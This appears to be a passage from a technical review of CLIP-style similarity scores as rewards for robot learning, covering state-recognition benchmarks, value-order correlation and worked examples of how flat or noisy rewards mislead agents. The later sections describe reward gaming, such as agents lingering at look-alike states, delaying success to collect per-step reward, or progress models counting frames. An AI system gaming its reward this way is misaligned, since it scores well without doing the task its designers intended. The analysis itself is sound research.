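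Fine distinctions may be present in the embeddings but have little effect on the similarity score. *LiteEmbed* (2026) examined the main directions along which CLIP's text vectors vary. The direction with the most variation separated broad categories, such as cats from cars, while the fourth was better at separating similar cat breeds. A cosine adds up contributions from all directions, so changes in other directions can easily outweigh a small, consistent difference in one. The analysis covered kinds of things rather than states, so it supports this explanation only by analogy.

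Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, suggest why objects take up so much of the space. The image encoder produces its vector without access to the caption, so during training it does best by representing what captions usually mention, mostly the names of objects. To test this, they trained models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and thickness, among other things. They changed how many of these attributes the captions mentioned but kept the pictures the same. They also manipulated the captions of a large set of web images.

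They concluded that the bias toward objects arises because captions contain less information than images. Their experiments support one step of the caption hypothesis, that what captions omit affects what the encoder represents, though for attributes such as colour rather than stages of a task. They also found that models with less object bias were not necessarily better at recognizing attributes, so reducing the bias may not be enough to make states easier to recognize.

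### Before and after

The before/after test by Kamath and colleagues has 200 questions, each pairing a photograph with two captions, one placing the scene before an event and the other after it. Five sizes of OpenCLIP scored between 52 and 59 percent, where guessing would score 50. The standard error with 200 questions is about 3.5 points, so the lowest scores are indistinguishable from guessing and the highest are only modestly above it. A sixth model, trained with additional captions translated from other languages, scored 51.5 percent.

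The smallest of the five sizes scored 58.5 percent, the second largest 59 and the largest 52, so scores did not rise steadily with size. Kamath and colleagues then fitted scaling curves to 32 OpenCLIP models, which differed in size, in the number of training images (80 million to 2 billion) and in how many examples they processed during training. As the computing power used in training increased, errors fell steeply on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but did not fall at all on the before/after test.

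Generative models did much better on the same questions.

| Model | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, five sizes | 52–59 |
| LLaVA-1.5, two sizes | 72.5–74.5 |
| Molmo, two versions | 78–80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 95 |
| o1 | 97 |
| People | 100 |

LLaVA-1.5 is the most informative of these for similarity rewards because it uses CLIP's own image encoder. It passes the encoder's vectors for many small patches of the image to a language model, whereas a similarity reward takes the cosine between the text vector and a single summary vector for the image. LLaVA-1.5's score of over 70 percent suggests that CLIP's encoder captures at least some of the relevant detail, which is then lost in the summary vector or in the comparison with the text. But the language model may also be selecting the more plausible caption based on general knowledge.

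The test depends heavily on how the text encoder handles two short words that wouldn't normally appear in a goal prompt such as "an open door". OpenCLIP's low scores show that it makes little use of a phrase that places a picture in time, but not that it gives pictures from before and after an event equal scores on a description of the result.

### Slightly open and fully open

*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tests distinctions closer to the stages of a robot task. It uses 404 pairs of frames from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday life. The two frames in a pair often look alike but differ in the state of one object, for example "a slightly opened door" and "a fully opened door". For each pair, a model has to match each frame to the right description, match each description to the right frame, and identify the change from four options. This requires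 five answers per pair, and random guessing would get all five right 1.56 percent of the time.

GPT-4o got all five right for 10.9 percent of the pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash for 6.2 percent, and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL, for 5.4 percent. Most of the other open-weight models scored at or below chance. Further training on millions of partly machine-generated descriptions, including "partially open cabinet", raised Qwen2.5-VL's score only to 7.2 percent.

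The test is severe because it requires five correct answers. The part in which a model chooses which of two frames fits a description is more relevant to rewards than the total score. GPT-4o chose correctly 71.5 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. It got both descriptions of a pair right for 50.5 percent of the pairs, against 25 percent for guessing. It did so for 63.6 percent of pairs whose frames differed significantly, but only 29.9 percent of pairs whose frames differed slightly. Successive frames of an episode differ slightly, so even a strong generative model of that period would have had trouble ranking them this way.

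The errors suggest that the models fail partly because of how they turn scores into answers. In 92.7 percent of the wrong answers, the models gave the same letter for both items, such as calling both cabinets open. Ukai and colleagues then assigned "A" to whichever image had the higher probability of "A". This sorted 73.8 percent of the pairs correctly, though with only two possible assignments, guessing would now get 50 percent. Like a reward, this procedure compares one score across two images, so a forced choice may understate how well a model's scores could rank frames. *STATUS Bench* did not test contrastive models, so whether the same holds for CLIP is unknown.

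*SPOC* (2025) replaces the single label with a finer task, marking in each video frame which parts of an object have already changed state. This shows partial progress, since a half-chopped vegetable has a chopped region and an intact one. Existing models that outline whatever a phrase describes often could not tell the two states apart.

Neither Kamath and colleagues nor Ukai and colleagues tested a model released in 2026. The newest generative models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so those models' scores probably understate what current models can do. The CLIP results are less outdated because CLIP's published weights have not changed and newer reward methods such as *Reward-Zero* still use CLIP scores.

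### Typical pictures

Scores are claimed to be high at prototypical end states, so it matters whether they follow people's judgments of what is typical. Psychologists measure typicality by asking people to give examples of a category or rate its members. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, for example.

*How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) compared CLIP with human typicality data for 27 categories. The data came from an earlier study in which 250 people listed as many members of each category as they could in 30 seconds. An item's typicality was the share of people who listed it. The researchers collected at least 20 web images per item, replaced the background with white in most categories, and scored the images against the category name, much as a similarity reward would.

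The average rank correlation between the image-text scores and human typicality was only 0.095. Comparing each picture with the average picture of its category gave 0.265, and comparing the items' names with the category name gave 0.412. CLIP's vectors therefore contain some information about typicality, but the image-text score hardly reflected it. The human measure may be a weak point, because it captures how readily a word comes to mind rather than how typical a picture looks.

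Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, used judgments about pictures instead. People had seen five pictures from the same category and chosen the most and least typical. Inbar and Golan tried to predict both choices from the image vectors of five encoders, including CLIP. The best combination of encoder and method was right 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing and about 33 percent for predictions based on other people's choices. That combination used an ordinary image classifier rather than CLIP, though its lead over the alternatives was not consistently significant. Image classifiers also did moderately well in Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), *The challenge of representation learning*, where the best correlation with typicality ratings for 7,500 word-image pairs was 0.40. Neither study compared an image with a sentence, which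 is what a similarity reward does.

*Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations* (Durovic, Mur and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence in the other direction. People saw a picture of one of five actions, such as cooking or golf, for 300 milliseconds and judged whether a word matched it. They said yes faster when the picture's CLIP vector was closer to the vector of the correct word. This closeness is nearly the same quantity as a similarity reward, and the study concerns actions rather than kinds of bird. An image-only network also predicted response times, though less well, so captions may not be essential to the effect.

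These results don't settle whether "prototypical" is the right word. People recognize typical pictures faster, so the result for actions fits the claim, but the low correlation for categories counts against a broad version of it. Neither study compared CLIP scores with people's ratings of how typical a picture was of a finished state such as "an open door".

### Common and rare pictures

A picture can be typical of its description without being common on the web, and the mathematics of contrastive training treats the two differently. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, explain what the similarity would measure in an ideally trained model:

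p(image | text) / p(image) = exp(a · cos) / Z(text)

The left side states how much more likely an image is among those with a given caption than among all images. On the right, a is the learned scale factor from CLIP's training, close to 100, and Z depends only on the text. By Bayes' rule, the left side also equals p(text | image) / p(text). Taking logarithms for one fixed sentence gives

cos = (1/a) · log p(text | image) + constant

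An ideal model's similarity reward would therefore rank images by how likely each is to have that sentence as its caption. This makes the caption hypothesis more precise. If people were ten times as likely to write "an open door" under a wide-open door as under a half-open one, the cosines would differ by log(10) / 100, or about 0.023. If they were equally likely to write it under both, both images would get the same reward.

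Photographer bias alone would not lower the score of half-open doors, because how often people photograph them cancels out of the formula's ratio. But a model trained on few such photographs has little data for estimating how people would caption them, so its scores for them may be erratic.

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, used the COCO validation images and captions to study where common and unusual images lie among CLIP's vectors. They argue that common images should lie near the average of all image vectors and unusual ones farther out. A caption for a common image often fits several other images in the training batch, but the loss counts those pairs as mismatches. A vector near the average reduces the resulting penalty by making the scores less sharp.

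Levi and Gilboa support this with a measure they call conformity, the average cosine similarity of one vector to all the others, which correlates at 0.9998 with similarity to the average vector. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures have to agree almost perfectly. For vectors of length 1, the average of the cosines is the dot product with the average vector. Images with high conformity did show everyday scenes "that could be found anywhere", but Levi and Gilboa did not count how often such scenes occurred in CLIP's training data.

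If they are right, common images would tend to get less distinctive scores rather than higher ones. The picture that scores highest for "a humanoid robot kneeling" could then be one that is unusual overall but that people would almost always caption that way.

### Frames from a simulator

The formula for an ideal model applies to images like those in the training data. Many agents in this field train in simulators, whose frames may resemble few images on the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) compared test images with LAION-400M, a set of 400 million web images. A CLIP model trained on that set was more accurate on test images that closely resembled images in the set. Removing training images based on their similarity to the test images also changed accuracy considerably.

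ChangeIt-Frames and *STATUS Bench* take their pictures from videos of real kitchens, workshops and homes. Neither includes simulator frames, where a drawer may be a plain grey box and the hand a metal gripper. CLIP may therefore score lower than its 61 percent on object states in the simulated scenes where researchers usually test similarity rewards, unless the simpler backgrounds make up for the unfamiliar look.

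## Scores measured frame by frame along successful demonstrations

Labelled still images can test whether an encoder can tell a whole apple from a sliced one, but a reward also has to rank the dozens of frames in between by progress. To test this, researchers score every frame of a successful demonstration video against the instruction and check whether the score rises. The frames don't need labels, because later frames normally show more progress than earlier ones.

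For a long time, researchers judged frame-by-frame scores by eye, from a handful of curves. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with a metric, the value-order correlation (VOC), and computed it for more than a thousand videos from 51 robot datasets.

### Calculating the value-order correlation

The rank correlation in VOC is Spearman's. To calculate it, rank the n frames from the lowest score to the highest, and let d be the difference between a frame's rank and its frame number. If no two scores are equal,

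VOC = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a video of a drawer being opened has only five frames, with these scores:

| Frame | Score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 6, so VOC = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. A score that rose at every frame would get 1, one that fell at every frame would get −1, and scores in random order would get 0 on average.

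VOC depends only on the order of the scores. Raising the last score from 0.27 to 0.90 leaves VOC at 0.7, and so does shrinking all the differences to a thousandth of their size. A score that is almost flat, with a little noise, and one that swings wildly both have a VOC near zero, so VOC can't distinguish the two faults in the claim that similarity scores are "flat or erratic" between start and goal.

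VOC also assumes that progress increases over time and that the camera records it. Ma and colleagues say it suits tasks with a single natural order better than wiping or stirring. Their own method, which uses a generative model to estimate progress, had an average VOC of −0.01 on DROID, a large collection of household robot videos. Many of the low-scoring videos they inspected had poor camera angles or showed little of the arm or the objects it was handling. A low VOC may therefore result from the video rather than the scoring method, and scoring the same videos with another method is one way to check.

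### CLIP similarity on real robot videos

Ziakas and Russo ran the most detailed test of similarity rewards along demonstrations, using them as baselines for their progress estimator, VITA. Their videos come from BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot demonstrations with instructions such as "Put red object into silver pot." The main test set has 287 pick-and-place demonstrations in a toy kitchen. Nine other sets change the surroundings, the task or the robot, with 200 demonstrations each (100 for sweeping).

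The table gives the average VOC for six methods. It leaves out one pick-and-place set, filmed in front of a laundry machine, where plain CLIP similarity scored 0.017.

| Method | Main set | Folding cloth (3 sets) | Sweeping | Different robot (4 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.038 | 0.031 to 0.108 | −0.129 | 0.023 to 0.042 |
| VLM-RM | 0.029 | 0.055 to 0.099 | −0.226 | −0.041 to 0.046 |
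| Trained head, one frame | 0.251 | 0.126 to 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.049 to 0.211 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, shuffled frames | 0.269 | 0.326 to 0.372 | 0.158 | 0.212 to 0.329 |
| Trained head with memory | 0.773 | 0.674 to 0.726 | 0.434 | 0.667 to 0.856 |
| VITA | 0.782 | 0.606 to 0.709 | 0.490 | 0.695 to 0.820 |

Plain CLIP similarity hardly followed the order of events in any of these sets. Goal-baseline regularization, the correction used in VLM-RM, did not help. With a baseline prompt describing the environment, VOC rose on five of the ten sets and fell on the other five.

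In the sweeping videos, the scores tended to fall as the robot swept the objects into a pile. If the scores were unrelated to the robot's progress, their correlation with it should average about zero. Some of the decline may be chance, since there were only 100 videos. If it isn't, something that changed steadily in the picture lowered the similarity to "Sweep into pile." Ziakas and Russo don't identify what it was.

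Bad camera angles cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, a generative model from 2024, scored about 0.27 on the main set. However, it had the advantage of receiving all the frames of a video together, in shuffled order, so it could compare them, while a similarity reward scores each frame alone.

Whether a model receives single frames or a whole video may matter a great deal. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini single frames from another dataset, its VOC was −0.08, compared with 0.74 when it had the whole shuffled video. Ziakas and Russo attribute CLIP's poor results to a lack of temporal modelling. If a generative model also fails when given one frame at a time, CLIP's near-zero VOC is weak evidence that the captions are the problem.

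Average VOCs are also hard to interpret. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their scores usually rise or fall together, and a single video can easily have a VOC far from zero by chance. An average of 0.038 might come from hundreds of curves with no clear trend, or from a mixture of strongly rising and strongly falling ones. VOCs are also difficult to compare between papers. Ma and colleagues reported 0.51 for videos from the Bridge collection, while Ziakas and Russo, using the same shuffling method but a later release of the same model and a different selection of videos, got roughly half that on their main set.

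### Reading progress or counting frames

The two trained heads in the table are small networks that predict how far through the demonstration a frame came, using CLIP's frozen vectors for the frame and the instruction. Frame 30 of a 60-frame video, for example, has a target of 0.5. Ziakas and Russo trained them on 2,986 pick-and-place demonstrations, all with one type of robot.

The single-frame head used the same CLIP vectors as the cosine but scored higher on all ten sets. The vectors must therefore contain some information about progress that the cosine with the instruction does not capture. It is less clear how much of that information concerns the task. The head may have learned, for instance, where the arm usually is toward the end of a demonstration. When both the robot and the surroundings changed, the head's VOC for stacking blocks dropped to 0.049, close to the cosine's 0.026.

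Adding memory raised VOC on the main set from about 0.25 to above 0.77. One trained head uses a recurrent network to carry a summary of earlier frames forward. VITA instead slightly updates part of its network after every frame, so its weights retain information from the video so far.

Memory could legitimately help the model distinguish moments that look the same, as in folding and unfolding a shirt, but it could also let the model simply count frames. A model that raises its estimate a little at each frame, whatever the picture shows, gets a VOC of 1, even without information about the video's length. Training encourages this because the videos averaged 69 frames and never exceeded 120, so the frame count alone predicts the target fairly well.

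Liang and colleagues included such a counter as a control in their benchmark of reward models. It output the elapsed time regardless of what the video showed. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any of the 27 real evaluators, but it scored zero at ranking attempts by how complete they were and at detecting setbacks.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) designed the reward model in *ReWiND* to discourage scoring progress by counting frames. They warn that a model can "cheat" if every frame carries a marker of its position, so they mark only the first frame. They also train on videos that run forward to a random point and then backward, with a target that falls during the backward part, so a model that only counts frames does badly on them.

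An ablation of VITA is consistent with counting but doesn't prove it. When Ziakas and Russo reset the model's memory before every frame, VOC on the main set dropped from 0.782 to 0.192. Resetting it but letting it adapt to a window of eight recent frames gave 0.196. If memory helped by letting the model compare each frame with the ones just before it, the window should have recovered some of the loss. However, this variant averages over the frames in the window, which discards their order. Memory might also help by retaining the start of the video, which a short window soon loses.

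Two other results are evidence against pure frame counting. A model that only counted frames would have a VOC of 1 on every set, but both models with memory stayed below 0.5 on sweeping. Such a model would also score equally well on good and bad videos, whereas VITA's VOC was higher for expert demonstrations than for any of five sets of videos from a heavily randomized controller. The recurrent head scored higher on the expert demonstrations than on four of the five sets, plain CLIP similarity on two, and VLM-RM on none. The five comparisons are not independent because they all use the same expert figure, and the randomized videos came with vaguer instructions such as "Move the cloth."

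The figures above 0.77 therefore show that a model with memory can put frames in order, perhaps partly by counting, but they are poor evidence that CLIP's vectors contain a detailed record of progress. The single-frame figure of 0.25 better indicates what this kind of head can extract from one picture, though a different head or more varied training data might raise it.

Playing a video backward can help show whether a model tracks progress or only counts frames, since a model that counts frames would give rising estimates even as the robot's work came undone. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) include this test in a benchmark of 35 two-armed tasks and show an example of a model whose values rise during reverse playback. They found that models that scored well on forward progress could still respond poorly when a task regressed. In the benchmark, robots also return to similar-looking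 states after doing different things, and a single-frame score can hardly distinguish these states.

### What a peak at the end does to VOC

VOC mainly reflects whether scores are informative along the way. It may say little about whether they are high at the end state, since VOC can be low even when the last frame always gets the highest score, if the other frames' scores are in random order.

Let m = (n + 1)/2, which is the average frame number and also the average rank. Spearman's correlation can be written as

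VOC = 12 / (n(n² − 1)) × Σ (t − m)(rank of frame t − m)

The last frame has both frame number n and rank n, so it contributes (n − m)² = (n − 1)²/4 to the sum. The earlier frames share the ranks from 1 to n − 1 at random. Each has an expected rank of n/2, which is ½ below m. Their values of t − m add up to −(n − 1)/2, so together they contribute (−½) × (−(n − 1)/2) = (n − 1)/4 on average. The whole sum is then n(n − 1)/4, and multiplying by the factor in front gives

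expected VOC = 3 / (n + 1)

For 50 frames this is 0.059. For 69 frames, the average length of VITA's training videos, it is 0.043, close to the 0.038 that CLIP similarity scored on the main set. A slight upward drift without a peak could produce the same number, so the match is not evidence of a peak. But this measure would barely separate a score that perfectly distinguishes the finished task but is useless before then from one that is useless throughout.

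The result changes if the finished state stays in view for longer. If the last k frames all score above the rest, and the order is otherwise random, the same reasoning gives

expected VOC = 3k(n − k) / (n² − 1)

In the simplest version of the claim, the score wanders and then stays high once the task is done. For a 50-frame demonstration with the finished state visible in the last five frames, that would give a VOC of 0.27. CLIP similarity's VOC was far below that on every set. A robot that puts a pot lid down usually has to let go and move away, so the finished state may well be visible for more than a frame or two. If it is, the low VOCs count against this version of the claim.

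They don't entirely rule out a high score at the end, because the score may also be high at the start. The gripper is often out of the way at the start and end of a demonstration and in front of the object in the middle. If hiding the object lowers the score, as in the invented example of the half-cut apple, the score will dip there. If the dip is symmetrical, the VOC is zero, however high the final score is.

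Telling these cases apart requires measuring the ending separately, for instance by comparing the final frames with the middle ones, or the final frames of successes with those of failures. Liang and colleagues did something like the second. For several attempts at the same task, they used a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) to check how well a model's final scores agreed with how much of the task each attempt had completed. Some of their results follow.

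| Evaluator | VOC | Agreement on endings |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.285 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.419 |

RynnValue, a model trained to predict the seconds left until completion, had scores that followed frame order much less closely than PRIMO-R1's, but it was better at judging endings. So a model with a mediocre VOC can still judge fairly well whether a task is done. Liang and colleagues did not test plain CLIP similarity, so it is unknown whether the same holds for it. The two general-purpose models, both from 2026, have much higher VOCs than the 2024 version of Gemini, but they received the frames in their original order, which makes a high VOC easier to get.

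These VOCs also measure something different from VITA's, because Liang and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which takes the size of the scores into account. For 50 frames whose scores are flat except for a jump at the last one, Pearson's correlation with time is √(3/51), or about 0.24. If tiny random differences break up the flat part, Pearson's correlation barely changes, but the expected Spearman value is the 0.059 calculated above. Reporting both correlations would roughly indicate whether scores with a near-zero VOC contain a large jump.

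Liu, Bai and colleagues (*VLP*, 2025) recorded simulated robot-arm trajectories at three levels to train a model of preferences. Expert trajectories complete the task, medium ones stop after half of its stages (for example, the gripper has grasped the drawer handle but not pulled it), and random ones do neither by design. Scoring the last frames of all three would directly test whether a similarity reward recognizes the finished state and whether it gives any credit for being halfway.

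### Individual curves and comparisons with other models

In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) plotted a similarity reward along one optimal trajectory for "Open a door with a revolving joint", the instruction from the opening example, in which the door stayed shut. They say the curve reflects partial progress but is noisy and poorly aligned with what the images show. This is consistent with the curve that Fu and colleagues plotted for pressing a button. However, the evidence is a single trajectory, chosen to motivate a new method, with no summary statistic.

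Ghosh and colleagues respond by summing the scores over a stretch of behaviour and using only the comparison between two totals. Summing can cancel errors that vary randomly between frames, but not a consistent error, such as a high score for every frame in which the gripper hovers near a closed door.

Curves from simple video games look better. *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (2023) reports that the similarity from a frozen CLIP model generally increased as the agent approached the goal in the platform game *CoinRun* and two maze games. Fine-tuning made the curves smoother and steeper. Rocamonde and colleagues also found their CLIP rewards highly correlated with the true reward, most of all with goal-baseline regularization. Frozen similarity scores can therefore rise along the way, even in pictures that look nothing like photographs. The curves may look better in these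 games because the agent gets visibly closer to its goal, whereas much of a pick-and-place demonstration consists of a gripper moving around a small object, but no one has compared the two kinds of task using the same measure.

Another comparison separates image goals from text goals. LIV is a contrastive model that its developers trained further on videos of people in kitchens, with an objective meant to make its scores track progress. Ma and colleagues tested it on 1,000 trajectories from 50 robot datasets. They describe its predictions as random when the goal was a sentence. For datasets without sentences, they used the last frame of each trajectory as the goal, and LIV did nearly as well as Gemini with shuffled frames.

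Some success with image goals is to be expected, because frames close to the end of a video resemble the last frame in every respect, including the arm's position and the lighting, so almost any measure of visual similarity will tend to rise. The result still shows that LIV's image vectors changed in an orderly way along many of these trajectories. When the goal is a sentence, connecting those changes to the words may be harder than detecting them, although the two kinds of goal came from different datasets. LIV's poor results with sentences also show that training on videos of whole activities does not guarantee a useful score curve on unfamiliar robots.

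RoboCLIP gives one score per episode, so it has no frame-by-frame curve to plot. *MVR* (2026) replaced RoboCLIP's S3D encoder with ViCLIP, a newer video model, for a comparison, but still gave one score per episode.

*Video-Language Critic* (2024) compares the shape of RoboCLIP's rewards with those of a model trained to score later frames above earlier ones. The newer model's rewards rose more smoothly over successful episodes and distinguished successes from failures better. All the models compared had already received further training on simulated robot tasks, so the comparison gives little evidence about encoders used without that training. It also relies on inspecting the curves by eye.

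*ReWiND* compares reward models on 17 simulated tasks that its own model had not seen, with five demonstrations of each. Zhang and colleagues scored every video against every instruction to test whether a model can recognize the task. They also examined how rewards relate to progress and to the outcomes of failed and partly successful attempts. Their model improved on the alternatives, which included LIV, RoboCLIP and Gemini with shuffled frames, by 23 to 74 percent across the reward measures. But it had the advantage of training on five demonstrations of each of 20 related tasks from the same simulator, which the unmodified LIV and RoboCLIP did not have.

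### Learning from expert demonstrations despite a low VOC

A score with a VOC near zero may still be useful as a reward. Ziakas and Russo trained policies with several of the same scores on ten simulated Meta-World tasks and found only small differences in performance. The table gives the average return, a measure of how well the trained policies performed, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Source of reward | Return | Interval |
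|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.760 | 0.722 to 0.791 |
| VLM-RM | 0.746 | 0.718 to 0.771 |
| Trained head, one frame | 0.785 | 0.759 to 0.809 |
| Trained head with memory | 0.777 | 0.734 to 0.814 |
| Meta-World's own dense reward | 0.779 | 0.750 to 0.804 |
| VITA | 0.815 | 0.785 to 0.838 |

CLIP similarity came within 0.02 of the simulator designers' hand-written reward, and the two intervals overlap between 0.750 and 0.791. The VOCs were measured on real videos, so CLIP's scores may have followed progress better in the simulator, but the training method is a more likely explanation.

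The policies learned offline, from 20 recorded demonstrations per task by Meta-World's expert policies, without trying any actions themselves. The algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning, uses the reward to estimate how much better each recorded action was than expected in that situation. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimates. If the reward is uninformative, the weights are roughly equal or vary at random, but the policy still learns to imitate an expert because every recorded action came from one.

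The published comparison doesn't include plain imitation or a constant reward, either of which would be a natural control, so it can't show how much of the 0.760 is due to CLIP. Ziakas and Russo also averaged only the middle half of the results from ten tasks and ten random seeds. This makes the average less sensitive to outliers, but complete failure on two of the ten tasks might lower a reward's score only slightly.

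Poor scores can harm a policy even when it learns from expert data. Ma and colleagues weighted each step of successful human demonstrations on a real two-armed robot by how much Gemini's progress estimate rose, and compared the result with plain imitation in ten trials per task. On the five tasks where the average VOC was at least 0.43, weighting did as well as plain imitation or better. On the two tasks with VOCs of 0.09 and 0.19 it did worse, with success rates out of 10 of 4 against 6 for opening a drawer and 4.67 against 7 for removing gears. Ten trials are too few to be sure of the result on any one task, but the pattern suggests that noisy estimates can give too much weight to the wrong moments of a good demonstration.

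Both experiments leave out the situation in which a bad reward is most dangerous, when an agent learning by trial and error finds a way to score highly without completing the task. A robot arm could learn to wait beside a closed door and collect a high score, but demonstrations of a door being opened contain no such episodes.

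## What a flat or noisy score does to a learning agent

An agent that learns by trial and error collects its own data, so errors in its reward affect where it goes as well as what it learns there. A few small examples with invented numbers show how. The aim in each is only to find which behaviour earns the most reward.

### A score that rises only at the end

Suppose the end of a task is 20 steps from the start, and an untrained agent moves forward or back at random, except at the start, where it can only move forward. It will take an average of 20², or 400, steps to reach the end. If the similarity score is 0.22 everywhere except at the end, where it is 0.28, the agent can't use the score to improve until it first gets there, because every failed attempt of the same length earns the same total. A sparse reward would have the same problem.

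Now suppose the score also rises at positions 5, 10 and 15, and the agent masters each stretch before exploring the next. It then needs four random walks of five positions, which take 25 movements each, or 100 in total. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for a random search through the settings of a policy network, where dividing the search into k stretches can shorten it by up to a factor of k. So a score that rises at only a few recognizable stages, rather than at every frame, would still help a great deal.

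In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained simulated robot arms with a sparse reward, repeating each experiment five times. Runs whose blind search happened to reach the goal soon found the best policy, but many others never reached it and earned nothing throughout training. A middling average can therefore come from a mix of complete successes and complete failures.

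The same problem affects training methods that compare several attempts at the same task. In an example from *Tev* (2026), which deals with language-model agents, each attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time, so 44 percent (0.95¹⁶) of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. With a sparse reward, the agent learns nothing from those groups.

However, a real similarity score always varies a little from frame to frame, and training will push the agent toward the frames that score higher.

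### Staying at a look-alike state

By step 10 of a 100-step episode, a robot arm might have reached a state that looks like the goal and scores 0.27. The true goal scores 0.28, but reaching it takes 30 more steps through frames that score only 0.22, perhaps because the gripper hides the handle on the way.

| Policy | Steps 11–40 | Steps 41–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the look-alike | 30 × 0.27 = 8.1 | 60 × 0.27 = 16.2 | 24.3 |
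| Go on to the goal | 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 | 60 × 0.28 = 16.8 | 23.4 |

The arm collects more total reward by staying at the look-alike, even though the goal has the highest score of any state. Crossing the valley takes 30 steps, and the arm receives 0.05 less on each than it would by staying, a total loss of 1.5. The goal then gives only 0.01 more per step than the look-alike, so the arm would need 150 steps there to make up the loss, and it has 60. The goal would have to score more than 0.295 for crossing to yield more reward than staying within this episode.

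A longer episode may not help, because most learning algorithms discount later rewards. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the value Müller and Kudenko use, the arm loses 1.30 in discounted reward crossing the valley and gains only 0.74 by staying at the goal forever, so it does best to stay at the look-alike however long the episode lasts.

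Engineers often add the similarity score to a true task reward. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, write the usual formula as

r = r_task + ρ · r_VLM

where ρ sets the weight of the score. With ρ = 1 and a single task reward of 1 for reaching the goal, going on earns 24.4 without discounting and just beats staying. With ρ = 2, staying wins again, by 48.6 to 47.8.

Even when continuing past the look-alike is the better policy, the agent may not discover it. Until it first reaches the goal, it finds only lower scores beyond the look-alike, so training steers it back. This may be why the arm never touched the door handle.

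### When finishing early costs reward

Both policies in that example run for the full 100 steps. In many tasks, however, success ends the episode, so a positive score at every step gives the agent a reason not to succeed. Suppose every frame scores 0.25 and the arm can open the door at step 40. If it does, it collects 40 × 0.25 = 10. If it leaves the door shut until the time limit, it collects 100 × 0.25 = 25. A bonus of 1 for success raises the total for opening the door to only 11. The bonus would have to exceed 15 for opening the door to give the higher total.

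Subtracting 0.30 from every score reverses the incentive. Each step now scores −0.05, so opening the door at step 40 gives a total of −2 and reaching the time limit gives −5. But if dropping an object also ends the episode, an arm that drops one at step 5 gets −0.25, which is better than either.

A constant like this makes no difference in episodes of fixed length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total. CLIP's training leaves the general level of its scores largely arbitrary, and the level can also change with the model. Zhou and colleagues plotted the scores of two adapted models, LIV and FuRL, along a successful button press, and the scores stayed below zero throughout. When episode length varies, whether an agent gains by finishing may therefore depend on a constant unrelated to the task.

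Rewards that don't use images can have the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts or delayed endings. Giving a bonus only once per milestone stops it from accumulating, but can still change which behaviour gets the most reward. Müller and Kudenko run every episode for a fixed number of steps and give a task reward of 1 for each step at the goal, so an agent that reaches the goal sooner gets more reward.

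### Errors larger than the signal

Now suppose the score does rise with progress, by 0.05 over 100 steps, or 0.0005 per step. Suppose also that each frame's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The error in the difference between two consecutive frames then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014, which is 28 times the rise per step.

With these numbers, a frame scores higher than the one before it only 51.4 percent of the time, but the last frame scores higher than the first 99.98 percent of the time. A score can therefore distinguish the start from the finish almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for choosing the next movement. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar weakness in a single expert button-press trajectory, where CLIP scores often oscillated or fell as the robot approached the goal.

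CLIP always gives the same image the same score, so an agent cannot average away the errors by repeating a step that produces identical frames. The apparent noise on a reward curve is a fixed error tied to the image's appearance, such as the angle of the arm or a shadow on the drawer. Averaging about 800 repetitions of the same step would reduce random error in the average difference to the size of the signal, but it leaves this fixed error unchanged. Averaging can help only if the appearance changes while the stage of the task stays the same, for example when CLIP scores images of the scene from several cameras.

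Neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors will be correlated, which makes individual steps less noisy. With a correlation of 0.99, the error in the difference between their scores shrinks to 0.0014, still almost three times the signal. But shared errors can also last for many steps, and a long run of low or high errors produces a valley or a look-alike state.

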